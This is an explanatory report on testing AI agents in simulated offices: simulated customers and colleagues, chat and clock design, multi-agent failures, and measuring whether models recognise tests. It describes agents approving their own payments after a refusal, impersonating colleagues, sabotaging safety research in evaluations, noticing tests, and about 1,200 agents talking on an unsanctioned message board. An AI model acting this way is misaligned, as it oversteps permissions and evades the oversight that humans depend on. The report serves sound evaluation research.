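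The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had picked three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many of five simulated runs the agent had passed, so the simulated success rate was 50%. The rate with American participants was close to this, at 45.2%, because the errors at different levels partly cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never passed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed in three of five simulated runs.

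To stop such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculated an expected calibration error, Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|, where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human runs at that level. The error was 15.1 points for the American participants.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers defined difficulty. An agent that can pass a task one time in five still has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. A second batch of simulated runs would probably have raised that 0% too. When the researchers later reran the simulator with a less polite prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the fall from 60% to 39%, though that fall is based on only three tasks.

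The agent also succeeded more often with White Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English (50.6%) than with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (39.4%), so a single default customer can't represent both groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were not statistically significant.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone in 62% of the human ones and 40% of the simulated ones. A company that debugged its agent with simulated customers would see plenty of the agent's own mistakes, but too few of the misunderstandings that real customers bring.

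In a larger comparison at Carnegie Mellon University, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, and 31 models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

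The transcripts suggest why. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed a name and a ZIP code, had to try again when the agent's lookup failed, and then couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, whereas GPT-4o played the same customer in full, courteous sentences and finished in three. In another task, GPT-4o approved three extra bags on a reservation that the agent had just said was for a different trip, whereas the human customer kept objecting that the agent had the wrong reservation. Zhou and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the differences, so the examples don't show how common such behaviour is.

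Zhou and colleagues summarised the gap by scoring each simulator from 0 to 100. The score averages six parts: communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification, reactions to errors, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. For each behaviour in the first four parts, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H using 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48. Its score for short messages was about 7. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

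The score weights all six parts equally, but some matter more than others for a given claim. A simulated user's excess politeness may have little effect on whether an agent pays the right invoice, whereas a simulated user who gives every reference number in the first message makes the job easier. The success rates also measure only what τ-bench checks. When Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had done what they wanted, participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures.

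### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

The participants in both studies were acting, and someone told to return an air purifier has no reason to decide halfway through that it isn't worth the trouble. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, therefore separates communicative fidelity (whether a simulator sounds like a person) from decision fidelity (whether it decides like one). Chen studied decisions using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these, 793 ended in a payment.

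For the main comparison, Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points each, gave a simulator the real messages so far and a profile of the parent, and had it write the parent's next message. A second model then labelled the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

| Share of messages | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
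| Non-buyers: deliberating | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers: deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers: deliberating | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator turned many refusals into interest, though it did not produce false sales. Where one real parent wrote "busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. The effect was strongest after a sales pitch, when real parents deliberated 45.3% of the time and simulated parents 75.2%. After a neutral question, the two hardly differed. A company that trained a sales agent against this simulator would reward the agent for pressure that real customers resist or ignore.

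Chen overstates the simulator's accuracy in saying that it reproduced buyers almost exactly. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding), simulated buyers were on average only 0.09 too keen, compared with 0.40 for simulated non-buyers. But the table shows that simulated buyers also deliberated too much. Their average error is small partly because they were too keen early and midway through the conversations and not keen enough near the end.

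Chen also tried to fix this by telling the simulator that it could be uninterested, stall or not answer. The average error across all parents shrank from 0.24 to −0.04, and non-buyers' resistance came within two points of the real figure. But simulated buyers were now too reluctant by 0.19, and the difference between the errors for buyers and non-buyers barely changed. Chen concludes that prompting can make a simulator disengage, but can't make it learn which parents should.

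The conclusion may be too harsh, because nobody could reliably make that distinction from the conversation alone. Suppose two parents have sent identical messages so far, but one is about to leave and the other is about to pay. Given only those messages, a perfect simulator would sometimes write "busy" and sometimes "how much?" On average, it would seem too keen compared with the parent who left and too reluctant compared with the one who paid. The instructed simulator erred in exactly those directions, so some of the remaining difference may arise because it had no information about what each parent privately wanted. This effect can't explain the excess deliberation under the original prompt, which is therefore stronger evidence of a defect.

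Chen didn't measure walking away directly, despite the paper's title. Chen made each comparison at a point where the real parent had written a message, so the data don't include the silence after a parent's last message. The study also covers only one service in one language, and no human checked the model's labels.

### What cooperative colleagues would hide

None of these studies tested a simulated manager or colleague, so their relevance to office tests is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because teams build simulated colleagues from the same kinds of models, as Xu et al. did in *TheAgentCompany*. The size of the bias may well differ, however, because a colleague usually has to answer eventually, unlike a customer, who can leave for good. A colleague may also care what the agent does with the reply.

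If the simulated finance manager answers the agent's first message with "Hi! Yes, that's approved, thanks for checking!", the agent pays the invoice properly and never has a reason to use the loose permission. After a hundred such runs, the team could report that the agent respects the approval rule, although they have hardly tested it. A real manager might answer three hours later, write "which one?" and go into a meeting, or refuse approval until she sees the delivery note. A delay tests whether the agent will wait. After an ambiguous reply, the agent has to ask again or guess, and after a refusal it has to tell someone that the invoice won't be paid today.

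Cooperative simulated colleagues would tend to make an agent look more capable and less inclined to break rules than it is, the latter because they remove the occasions for breaking them. They could also make a bad habit look good. An agent that asks the manager twelve questions, ten of which it could have answered from the shared drive, will do well with a simulator that replies to all twelve, whereas a real manager might stop reading after the fourth.

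A fixed script in which the manager plausibly refuses is enough to show that an agent can approve its own payment after a refusal. It is also a safer way to test whether a deadline causes the behaviour, because a free-running simulator might respond to the agent's urgency with a softer refusal. Data on how often real managers delay, hedge and refuse are needed only to estimate how often agents will do this in a real office.

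### Prompts, training and human checks

Prompts are the easiest thing to change, but changing them has inconsistent effects. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings, asking GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave simulated customers names and cities from particular countries, which reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyans by 8.6.

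Prompts work better for creating a particular kind of difficult person than for reproducing a population. *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues) builds personas with seven adjustable personality dimensions and ten adversarial types, which a team can use to look for an agent's weaknesses. In an office test, the team can also write the manager's decision into her private facts, for instance that she will refuse until she sees the delivery note. The simulator then only has to word the refusal and stick to it. Chen similarly suggests a separate model of the person's willingness that limits how cooperative the simulator can be. The team still has to find out how often real managers refuse.

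A simulator trained on real conversations could in principle learn this from the data. The evidence so far is discouraging but limited. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had trained to act as users or to behave more like people. The models scored between 46.9 and 67.2, well below the best general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues think these models struggled to follow complicated role instructions. They did not train their own simulator on customer conversations, so that approach may still work.

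Such a simulator also needs a test on situations outside its training data. Google Research's *ConvApparel* trains one only on conversations with a good shopping agent, then pairs it with a bad agent to test whether its simulated frustration rises as people's did. For a simulated manager, the bad agent might ask for the same approval three times. A simulator trained only on completed conversations would have no examples of people giving up. In Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*, the engineer Spurthi Tallam points out that the training records must include unanswered messages and chats abandoned after one turn.

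The remaining option is to accept that the simulator is biased and measure the bias. Zhou and colleagues recommend running every task with simulators, then repeating a smaller set with people, spread across domains and difficulty levels. Testers can then use the smaller set to correct the overall score.

For example, suppose an agent passes 76% of 200 tasks with simulated colleagues, and the team also runs 40 of them, chosen at random, with people playing the colleagues. In five of the 40, the agent passes with the simulator but fails with people, and in one the reverse happens. The simulator has inflated the score by (5 − 1)/40, or 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 66%. Its margin of error is roughly 12 points, compared with about 15 if the team used the 40 human runs alone. The simulated runs reduce the margin slightly because the agent mostly passed and failed the same tasks with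 both. If the results had differed on 12 of the 40 tasks instead of six, the simulated runs would not have reduced it.

A team comparing two agents needs to test both with real users, because the simulator may inflate one agent's results more than the other's. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes a stricter check, an intraclass correlation of at least 0.70 between success rates with simulated and real users. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the version it recommends falls when the simulator is consistently too easy, even if the ranking is correct. A company that only wants to pick the better agent could accept a simulator that fails this check but ranks agents in the same order as tests with real users.

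The human runs also have a weakness if the participants are paid role-players. Someone playing a finance manager will type like a person, but the budget isn't hers and she won't have to explain a missing £7,200 to anyone, so her decisions may differ from a real manager's. Such runs can correct for how colleagues communicate, but the team needs some replies from managers who are approving real payments to correct for what they decide.

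## Chat channels, schedules and many agents at once

Suppose the finance manager approves the £7,200 invoice in a chat message at 14:10. Her approval can affect what the agent does only if the agent has access to that channel and reads the message before acting. The result therefore depends on the chat system and the timing, even if the simulated manager is perfectly realistic. Tests with several agents often simplify both by making the agents speak in a fixed order, showing them all one transcript of everything said so far, and pausing the simulated office while each one thinks.

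### What a chat system has to reproduce

When everyone shares a single transcript, they all see every message. If the manager writes a message meant only for her deputy saying that she has approved the invoice, the agent sees it too, so the researchers can't learn whether the agent would have asked about approval. They also can't test whether it would leak a secret, since everyone already knows it. *Trilemma* could study secrecy because some of its facts appeared only in private messages.

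Threads matter because approvals at work are often so short that only the thread shows what they refer to. Suppose the manager writes "yes, go ahead" in a thread about a courier's bill. If the replica flattens threads into one list, her reply may appear just below the agent's question about the packaging invoice. The agent then pays that invoice, and the team records the mistake as the agent misreading an approval, although the team's own software caused it.

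Message history and identity cause similar problems. The deputy's authority to approve payments may be recorded only in last month's messages, and whether an agent that joined the channel this morning can read them depends on the company's settings. In *TheAgentCompany*, colleagues had accounts, and an agent renamed one of those accounts. In a plain transcript, the speaker's name may be only text at the start of a line, so an agent can write a line that appears to come from the finance manager. A chat server would put the agent's own name on that line, and a team has to reproduce this behavior if it wants to claim that its agent impersonates colleagues.

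Builders also have to decide which events trigger a notification. *ARE* (2025) describes Meta's platform for simulated environments, where this is a setting with three levels. At the lowest, the agent is notified only of messages from its user. The middle level adds emails, chat messages and calendar events, and the highest covers everything. Events still happen without a notification, and the agent can find them by opening the inbox. The lowest level therefore shows whether an agent checks for replies unprompted, whereas an agent that never checks can look attentive at the highest level.

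A test can reproduce these access rules without a realistic clock. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed turns. Before each turn, an agent receives the public facts that the rules let it see, plus private facts such as how much it can still produce. This lets researchers study who shares what with whom, but not what happens when a message arrives late.

### Clocks that stop and clocks that run on

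*ARE* points out that in τ-bench and in SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, the environment pauses while the agent works. Nothing can change, for example, between the agent reading a ledger and making a payment.

A stopped clock also distorts the invoice test. The agent has asked the manager for approval and has no answer. If time doesn't pass, "today" never ends, and the agent can't wait until three o'clock and check again. It can only go ahead or give up. In some runs, it may approve its own payment because of the stopped clock rather than a tendency to act without waiting.

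In ARE, the clock runs while the model is generating a response, so if a step takes the model two minutes, two minutes also pass in the simulated office. Builders can schedule an event for a fixed time, such as the bank's cut-off at 16:00, or relative to another event, such as a complaint from the supplier two hours after the agent's first reply. An event can also depend on a condition. For example, the manager might ask a question only if the agent has scheduled a payment. A recurring job, such as a payment run every Friday, is a series of such events.

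New notifications enter the model's context just before its next step, so an urgent message can't interrupt a step that has already begun. The longer the model spends reasoning in that step, the later the message reaches it.

The agent can also call a tool that waits for a set time or until the next notification. The simulation then jumps from one event to the next, so hours of office time take minutes to run. With this tool, our agent could wait for the manager all afternoon while the deadline approached.

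But in the phone-like environment that Meta released with ARE, the clock stops whenever the agent has reported to its user and is waiting for the user's next message. If the finance manager is the user, her three-hour silence takes no simulated time. To keep the delay, a builder who copies this environment has to make her a contact in the chat application and schedule her replies as events.

### What changed when the clock ran

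*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,120 scenarios set in this phone environment. People wrote 800 of them, and the other 320 are modified versions with extra noise or extra agents. In one timed scenario, the agent asks several colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

The researchers ran the timed scenarios twice, once with the clock running while the model was thinking and once in an "instant" mode that removed this delay. The table gives the share of scenarios that each of two models passed. "Execution" scenarios require long sequences of actions.

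| | Execution | Timed, clock running | Timed, instant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% | 26.7% |

GPT-5 wins the comparison if the clock stops while models think, but loses if the clock keeps running. More reasoning improved its results on long tasks and worsened them on timed ones. With minimal reasoning, it passed 31.9% of the execution scenarios and 5.2% of the timed ones. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well be both faster and more capable, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The change in ranking is the more durable finding, because it shows that a company comparing two suppliers with the clock stopped can choose the wrong one for urgent work.

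Thinking time doesn't explain all the failures, since both models still failed about two-thirds or more of the timed scenarios in instant mode. Some of these scenarios call for several actions at almost the same moment, and the harness allowed only one tool call per step. The deadlines may also be so tight that people working against the same clock might have missed some of them. Froger and colleagues say that human annotators can solve every task but are slower than all the models, partly because of their interface.

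The clock matters more in an office when the agent's thinking time is long relative to the deadline. An agent that needs ten minutes for an invoice is unaffected if the invoice is due by the end of the day, but one that has only two minutes to stop a payment before the bank sends it could fail every time.

A running clock also makes the score depend on the speed of the model provider's servers. Froger and colleagues reduced this problem by pausing the clock during each response and then advancing it by the simulated generation time, so that outages and rate limits would not distort the timing. The model's ordinary response speed still affects the score, however, and a provider can change that speed from one week to the next. Teams that report timed results should therefore also report how long the model took per step.

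The effect of interruptions is harder to isolate. In one group of scenarios, something changes while the agent works, such as a friend proposing a different time for a viewing. GPT-5 with high reasoning passed 40.4% of these, a much lower share than of the execution scenarios, but the tasks also differ in other ways. Another group adds both irrelevant emails and random tool failures to existing scenarios. GPT-5 passed 35.4% of these, but we can't tell whether the emails or the failures did more harm. A team could measure how interruptions affect its agent by adding them and changing nothing else.

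### Many tasks in one working day

The invoice agent has had only one task so far, but a real accounts clerk might have thirty. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), a project at Microsoft, builds "digital employees" that have a job description, a memory and working hours. The default day runs from 8:00 to 18:00, with up to ten minutes of random variation at either end. Each morning the agent writes a plan of six to twelve tasks. It then works in cycles that start at least five minutes apart. In each cycle, it retrieves relevant memories, chooses a task, works on it and stores a summary. It skips a task after three failed attempts.

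Digital employees share no memory and communicate only by email and Microsoft Teams. An agent picks up new messages in its next cycle and always finishes the current one first, so a reply can take hours if the agent is busy operating an application. If a company's staff usually answer chat messages within minutes, these agents could be much harder to coordinate with.

Jaye and colleagues tested how well agents handle a heavy workload. They took 46 office tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that normally gives agents one task at a time, and put about 12 or all 46 of them into a single prompt. They ran three agents that operate a computer through its screen, first alone and then under the CORPGEN software.

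| Share of tasks completed | Alone, about 12 tasks | Alone, 46 tasks | With CORPGEN, about 12 tasks | With CORPGEN, 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| computer-use-preview | 16.7% | 8.7% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| Hierarchical version of computer-use-preview | 25.0% | 14.1% | 25.0% | 17.4% |

Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work*, a summary for a general audience, gives the fall from 16.7% to 8.7% as the result "across all systems", but it is the result for only one of the three systems. The summary also claims that CORPGEN maintained or improved completion rates at higher loads, although the hierarchical agent's rate fell from 25.0% to 17.4% even with CORPGEN.

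These percentages are based on very few successes. The fall from 16.7% to 8.7% compares two successes in 12 tasks with four in 46. One more success or failure among the 12 would have moved the first figure by eight points, and those 12 may have been easier than the other 34. All three agents got worse, which is some evidence of a real effect, but two of them use the same model and all three had the same tasks. The widely quoted gain from 4.3% to 15.2%, or from two completed tasks to seven, comes from a separate experiment that grouped the tasks by application. In the mixed session, the same agent went from two completed tasks to four.

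The test also left out most of what makes an office day difficult. The prompt listed every task from the start, no colleague sent a message during the work, and no session lasted longer than six hours. Microsoft says that some of its agents take on leadership roles and that the resulting organisation behaves like a real one. Jaye and colleagues are more careful, leaving the evaluation of collaboration to future work and acknowledging that they had no data on how people in a company behave.

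### How a real office spends its day

Some data of this kind now exist for one office. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses video from eleven cameras that recorded a four-room shared office for a working week. The 43 hours of video show 55 people, most of them visitors. The study had language models simulate eight-hour days for the five people who appeared most often, and compared six ways of describing a person to a model. Because it measures simulated humans rather than working agents, it bears on how a builder should schedule the finance manager's day, but not directly on the invoice agent.

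Each moment of the day had one of six labels, such as using a computer, talking or being out of the room. Real people switched activity 26.7 times a day on average. Models given a name alone, a written description or examples of the person's real days produced 10.8 to 15.0 too few switches. Two other methods chose activities partly or wholly from statistics on what the person usually did next and at that time of day. They produced 32 and 38 too many switches, so their totals were more than double the real figure.

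These two methods came much closer to how people divided their time. Their error was 0.010, against 0.19 to 0.24 for the others, where 0 is a perfect match. But the statistics came from the same recordings used for the comparison, so some of that agreement is built in. The large error in the number of switches is more informative because it appeared despite this advantage.

All six methods also made a person's days too similar to each other. Two real days of the same person differed by 0.097 on average, on the same kind of scale. Simulated days differed by at most 0.064, and by only 0.018 with the method that chose activities by statistics alone. Cheng and colleagues caution that five people in one office can't support general conclusions.

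If the simulated manager reads her messages only when she changes activity, the agent will wait for long stretches if she rarely changes and get an answer every few minutes if she changes too often. If her days are all alike, the simulation can miss the afternoon when she is unreachable, which may be the only time the agent would consider approving the payment itself. To estimate how often that happens, builders would do better to take her response times from the company's chat records than to generate her schedule with a model.

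### Two agents and a late message

Delays matter more once two agents share the work. Suppose a purchasing agent checks deliveries and a payments agent arranges payments. Both can post in a shared channel and write to Dana, the clerk who releases payments. This morning, the purchasing agent learns that some of the packaging arrived damaged and that the supplier will send a corrected invoice for £6,300.

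When the agents take turns, the purchasing agent goes first. It posts the news in the channel and asks Dana to hold the £7,200 payment. The payments agent then reads the channel and sends Dana nothing, so the only instruction Dana has is the correct one.

Now let the clock run. Both agents start at 10:00, and each sees new messages only at the beginning of a step.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
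| 10:00:00 | Both agents read the channel, which is empty, and begin a step. |
| 10:00:40 | The purchasing agent posts that a corrected invoice is coming. |
| 10:00:50 | The purchasing agent writes to Dana: "Please hold the £7,200 payment." |
| 10:01:10 | The payments agent finishes its first step and writes to Dana: "The £7,200 is approved, please pay it today." |
| 10:01:11 | The payments agent begins its next step and reads the post. |

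Dana now has two conflicting instructions, and the newer one is based on older information. If she follows it, the company will overpay by £900. The models, their prompts and the facts are the same as before.

Reversing the order of the turns wouldn't expose the problem. The payments agent would tell Dana to pay, and the purchasing agent would correct this on the next turn. If Dana acts only after both have spoken, the correction always arrives in time, so the test would never show whether the payments agent notices at 10:01:11 that its instruction is out of date, or how quickly it withdraws the instruction.

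A team can measure this by starting every run from the same state and changing only the delivery delay, such as zero, one minute and ten minutes. It should log when each message was sent, delivered and added to the recipient's context. A reviewer who sees only the sending times will think the payments agent ignored a warning that it had not yet read.

Turn-taking is still a fair model of some work. For example, if the accounting software won't release a payment until purchasing has signed off on the delivery, the agents act one after the other.

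### Why good agents can make a bad team

Reid and colleagues argue that a company can't conclude its agents will work well together just because each works well when tested alone. They write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", and several of the failures they describe can't appear in a test with one agent.

Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents check invoices for altered bank details, and each misses 5% of the forgeries. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss about one forgery in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they overlook the same things, all three could miss one in 20. The team can measure this overlap by giving each agent the same forged invoices separately and comparing which ones they miss, not just how many.

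Errors can also grow as agents relay them. If the first agent misreads the due date on an invoice and reports it as fact, the second may never open the invoice. Even if it does, it may defer to what the first agent said, a tendency Reid and colleagues call conformity bias. To check whether the second agent would have made the same mistake on its own, the team can show it the invoice with and without the first agent's message.

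Froger and colleagues tested a version of such teamwork by taking applications away from the main agent and giving each one to a helper agent. The main agent could use an application only by messaging its helper. GPT-5 with high reasoning, the best performer overall, passed 17.9% of these scenarios, fewer than GPT-5 with low reasoning (24.6%) or Claude 4 Sonnet (27.9%). In the main comparison, the helpers always ran on the same model as the main agent, which may not be true of many company deployments.

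In a smaller experiment, a team of Llama 4 Maverick agents passed 8.5% of the scenarios and a team of Claude 4 Sonnet agents passed 29.3%. Two mixed teams, each with one model as the main agent and the other as the helpers, passed 16.2% and 18.3%. The stronger model therefore helped in either role. However, the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which mixed team got which score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company should spend more on the main agent or on the helpers.

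Chen and colleagues study how teams fail, using four exercises from research on human groups. In one, each agent repeatedly chooses between a private investment and a shared pool that earns more in total but splits the proceeds equally. In a failed run, the agents discussed the choice and agreed that the private return was "too reliable to risk on the group pot". They communicated without trouble, but the group did worse than it could have.

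When the researchers restricted messages, the share of investments that Llama 4 agents put into the pool fell from 61.2% to zero. The paper's figures don't support its statement that cooperation dropped in all four models. With the standard prompt, two of the models had never cooperated, even before the restriction. With a second prompt, which explained theories of collaboration, Qwen3.6's cooperation rose from 56.8% to 83.1% under the restriction.

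The effect of group size is more consistent, at least with the second prompt. As groups grew from three agents to nine, cooperation fell in all four models, but the agents' reported confidence in their shared understanding didn't. On a scale up to 1, that confidence stayed the same for Llama 4 and rose by 0.01 for two models and by 0.05 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. An agent's reported confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether its team is aligned. Less cooperation didn't always mean lower earnings, since agents running on Claude 4.6 Sonnet earned almost three times as much in groups of nine as in groups of three.

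In another exercise, a guide describes a route in words and a follower draws it. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.98 when the guide could watch the drawing. But they also write that the guide could already see it in the baseline, so the comparison is hard to trust until they clear this up. If the result holds, an office test that gives agents a chat channel but no shared document would make them look worse at coordinating than they are.

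Many of these figures probably rest on very few runs. In an exercise where three agents pool what they know to choose a candidate, every reported accuracy is 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100%, as you would expect if each figure came from a single group of three. The exercises are good for finding ways a team can fail, but they provide too little data to rank models.

Some of the agents that a real office deals with will belong to other companies. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. When agents cross these boundaries, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls cover. If the packaging supplier uses an agent to chase its invoices, our test team doesn't know the agent's model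 or instructions and can't load a copy of it. The team can invent several versions, such as one that answers slowly and one that falsely claims the finance manager has already approved the payment. Testing against these versions shows how the company's own agent reacts to each, but not how often it will meet them.

### Channels that nobody planned

Agents may also create channels beyond those the builder gave them. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A single incident can't show how often this happens.

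The chat log may therefore not contain everything the agents told each other, so a reviewer who finds no sign of coordination there can't rule it out. Runs that share any infrastructure may also not be separate observations. If a test team runs the invoice test 500 times in parallel and the agents can exchange notes, one agent's discovery that it can approve its own payments could spread to the rest. The measured rate of self-approval would then describe one connected group rather than 500 independent runs. A shared folder that nobody clears between runs could have the same effect by accident.

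## Measuring how closely the simulation resembles real work

Once the simulated office has files, colleagues and a running clock, the test team can compare it with the real one. If the company already uses an agent for some of its accounts work and has kept the transcripts, the team can check whether the target model can tell them from test transcripts. If it can't, the simulation has passed a demanding check, though this isn't enough to show that it is realistic. The main studies of such checks use programming agents, whose sessions researchers can record from their own work, so applying the results to an accounts office requires some extrapolation.

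### Counting unprompted mentions of testing

The simplest measure is how often the target model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. A language model scanned the transcripts for mentions of testing, and people reviewed those it flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting and in 26.5% when it didn't. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the rates were 17.1% and 12.7%, respectively.

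A model that mentions the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it is being tested. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned as though the situation were real. A model that never mentions testing is even harder to interpret. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. In *SayDo*, most of the suspicious episodes came from a single open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while the GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for a firm conclusion. A company that compares two suppliers by how often their models mention testing may therefore be comparing how much reasoning each supplier reveals.

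The count also depends on what researchers include. Souly and colleagues built their test on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for running tests with an auditor. The auditor can rewind a conversation and try again, and it often does so after the target voices suspicion. Counting only the final version would miss that suspicion, so the researchers report separate figures for the final version, any version and the average. Taraz and colleagues use a second judge to sort each flagged sentence by subject, so that a remark about when the simulation will read the task board doesn't count as reasoning about what a grader wants.

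A model used as a judge can be poor at rating how much suspicion an agent voices. In Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, one researcher rated 65 transcripts for voiced suspicion on a scale from 1 to 10, and several models scored the same transcripts. Opus 5's scores correlated at 0.82 with the human ratings when it scored only suspicion, and at 0.76 when it scored some 40 qualities at once. For the older GPT-5.4, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.16. When GPT-5.4 scored all the qualities at once, its suspicion scores were almost three points too low on average, enough to make a test that aroused plenty of suspicion look nearly free of it.

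### Questioning the model afterwards

A more direct approach is to load the finished transcript back into the model's context and ask the model whether it came from a test. This can reveal suspicion that didn't appear in the transcript, but the question itself can also cause suspicion. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). Its ratings clustered around a few values, and it sometimes confidently rated real programming sessions as tests.

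The answers are therefore hard to interpret unless the team asks the same question about real transcripts. If the model answers "test" for 40% of the simulated accounts sessions and 35% of the real ones, the simulation has probably added only about five percentage points. Souly and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that the models reported a test at similar rates for real programming sessions and simulated versions of the same work, but much more often for the sabotage scenarios.

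### Comparing pairs and calculating a realism win rate

In a paired comparison, the judge reads a test transcript beside a real one. In their prompt, Kissane and colleagues tell the judge that one of the two is from a test and ask it to rank them by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the test transcript as more realistic.

Suppose our test team has 10 test transcripts and 20 real ones. The judge compares every test transcript with every real one, in random order, which makes 200 comparisons. If it finds the test transcript more realistic in 46 of them, the realism win rate is 46/200, or 23%. In the other 77%, the judge correctly picked the real transcript as more realistic.

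This figure is less precise than one from 200 independent comparisons, because each of the ten test transcripts was used in 20 comparisons. If the transcripts' individual win rates were spread fairly evenly between 5% and 45%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 13% to 33%. Treating the comparisons as independent would give 17% to 29%. Adding test transcripts would narrow the interval much more than adding comparisons of the same ten.

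A judge that couldn't tell simulated transcripts from real ones would score them at 50% on average, but one particular set of real transcripts may not score 50% against another. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) compared ten real programming sessions with 30 other real ones, and the ten won only 43% of the time. Tests that continued those ten sessions won 42%, and tests that an auditor built from scratch won 29%. The tests built from scratch therefore scored about 14 points below the ten real sessions, a smaller gap than the 21 points found by comparing them with 50%.

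Ahlqvist and colleagues describe unprompted mentions as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, since a model can suspect a test without saying so. They argue that prompted recognition is probably closer to an upper bound, because the judge knows that one transcript is a test, can compare it with a real one, and has no other work to do. A working agent sees only its own session and may never consider whether it is being tested.

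Neither bound is strict. A scanner can mistake a passing remark for suspicion, which makes the lower figure too high. A judge weaker than the target model can miss clues that the target would notice. In an experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the same auditor tested three models on largely the same scenarios, and each model then judged its own tests. The win rate was 66% for Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Haiku, the smallest of the three, rated the tests as more realistic than real conversations, so a team that relied on it as a judge would think its simulation needed no more work.

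### Suspicion caused by the task or by the environment

In the invoice test, the agent might become suspicious because the simulated bank always replies within the same second, which Souly and colleagues call environment-driven suspicion. It might also become suspicious because an urgent invoice, an absent manager and an unguarded approval button all appear on the same morning, which they call task-driven suspicion. Better software can remove the first kind, but the second would remain even if the team moved the episode into a real office.

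To separate the effect of the task from that of the environment, the researchers started with records of the UK AI Security Institute's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A language model summarised the task in each session, and an auditor gave these tasks to the target model in a simulation. Because these were ordinary tasks that people had really set, any remaining signs of a simulation had to come mainly from the environment. The researchers also ran their sabotage scenarios in the same simulation to see what signs an unusual task added.

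The researchers had first improved the simulation because Petri's auditor, when given little guidance, tended to invent suspiciously convenient tools and write obviously fake results. They inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to its model, and copied Claude Code's tools and its way of managing context. Sonnet 4.5 judged the original Petri transcript more test-like than the improved one in 74% of pairs.

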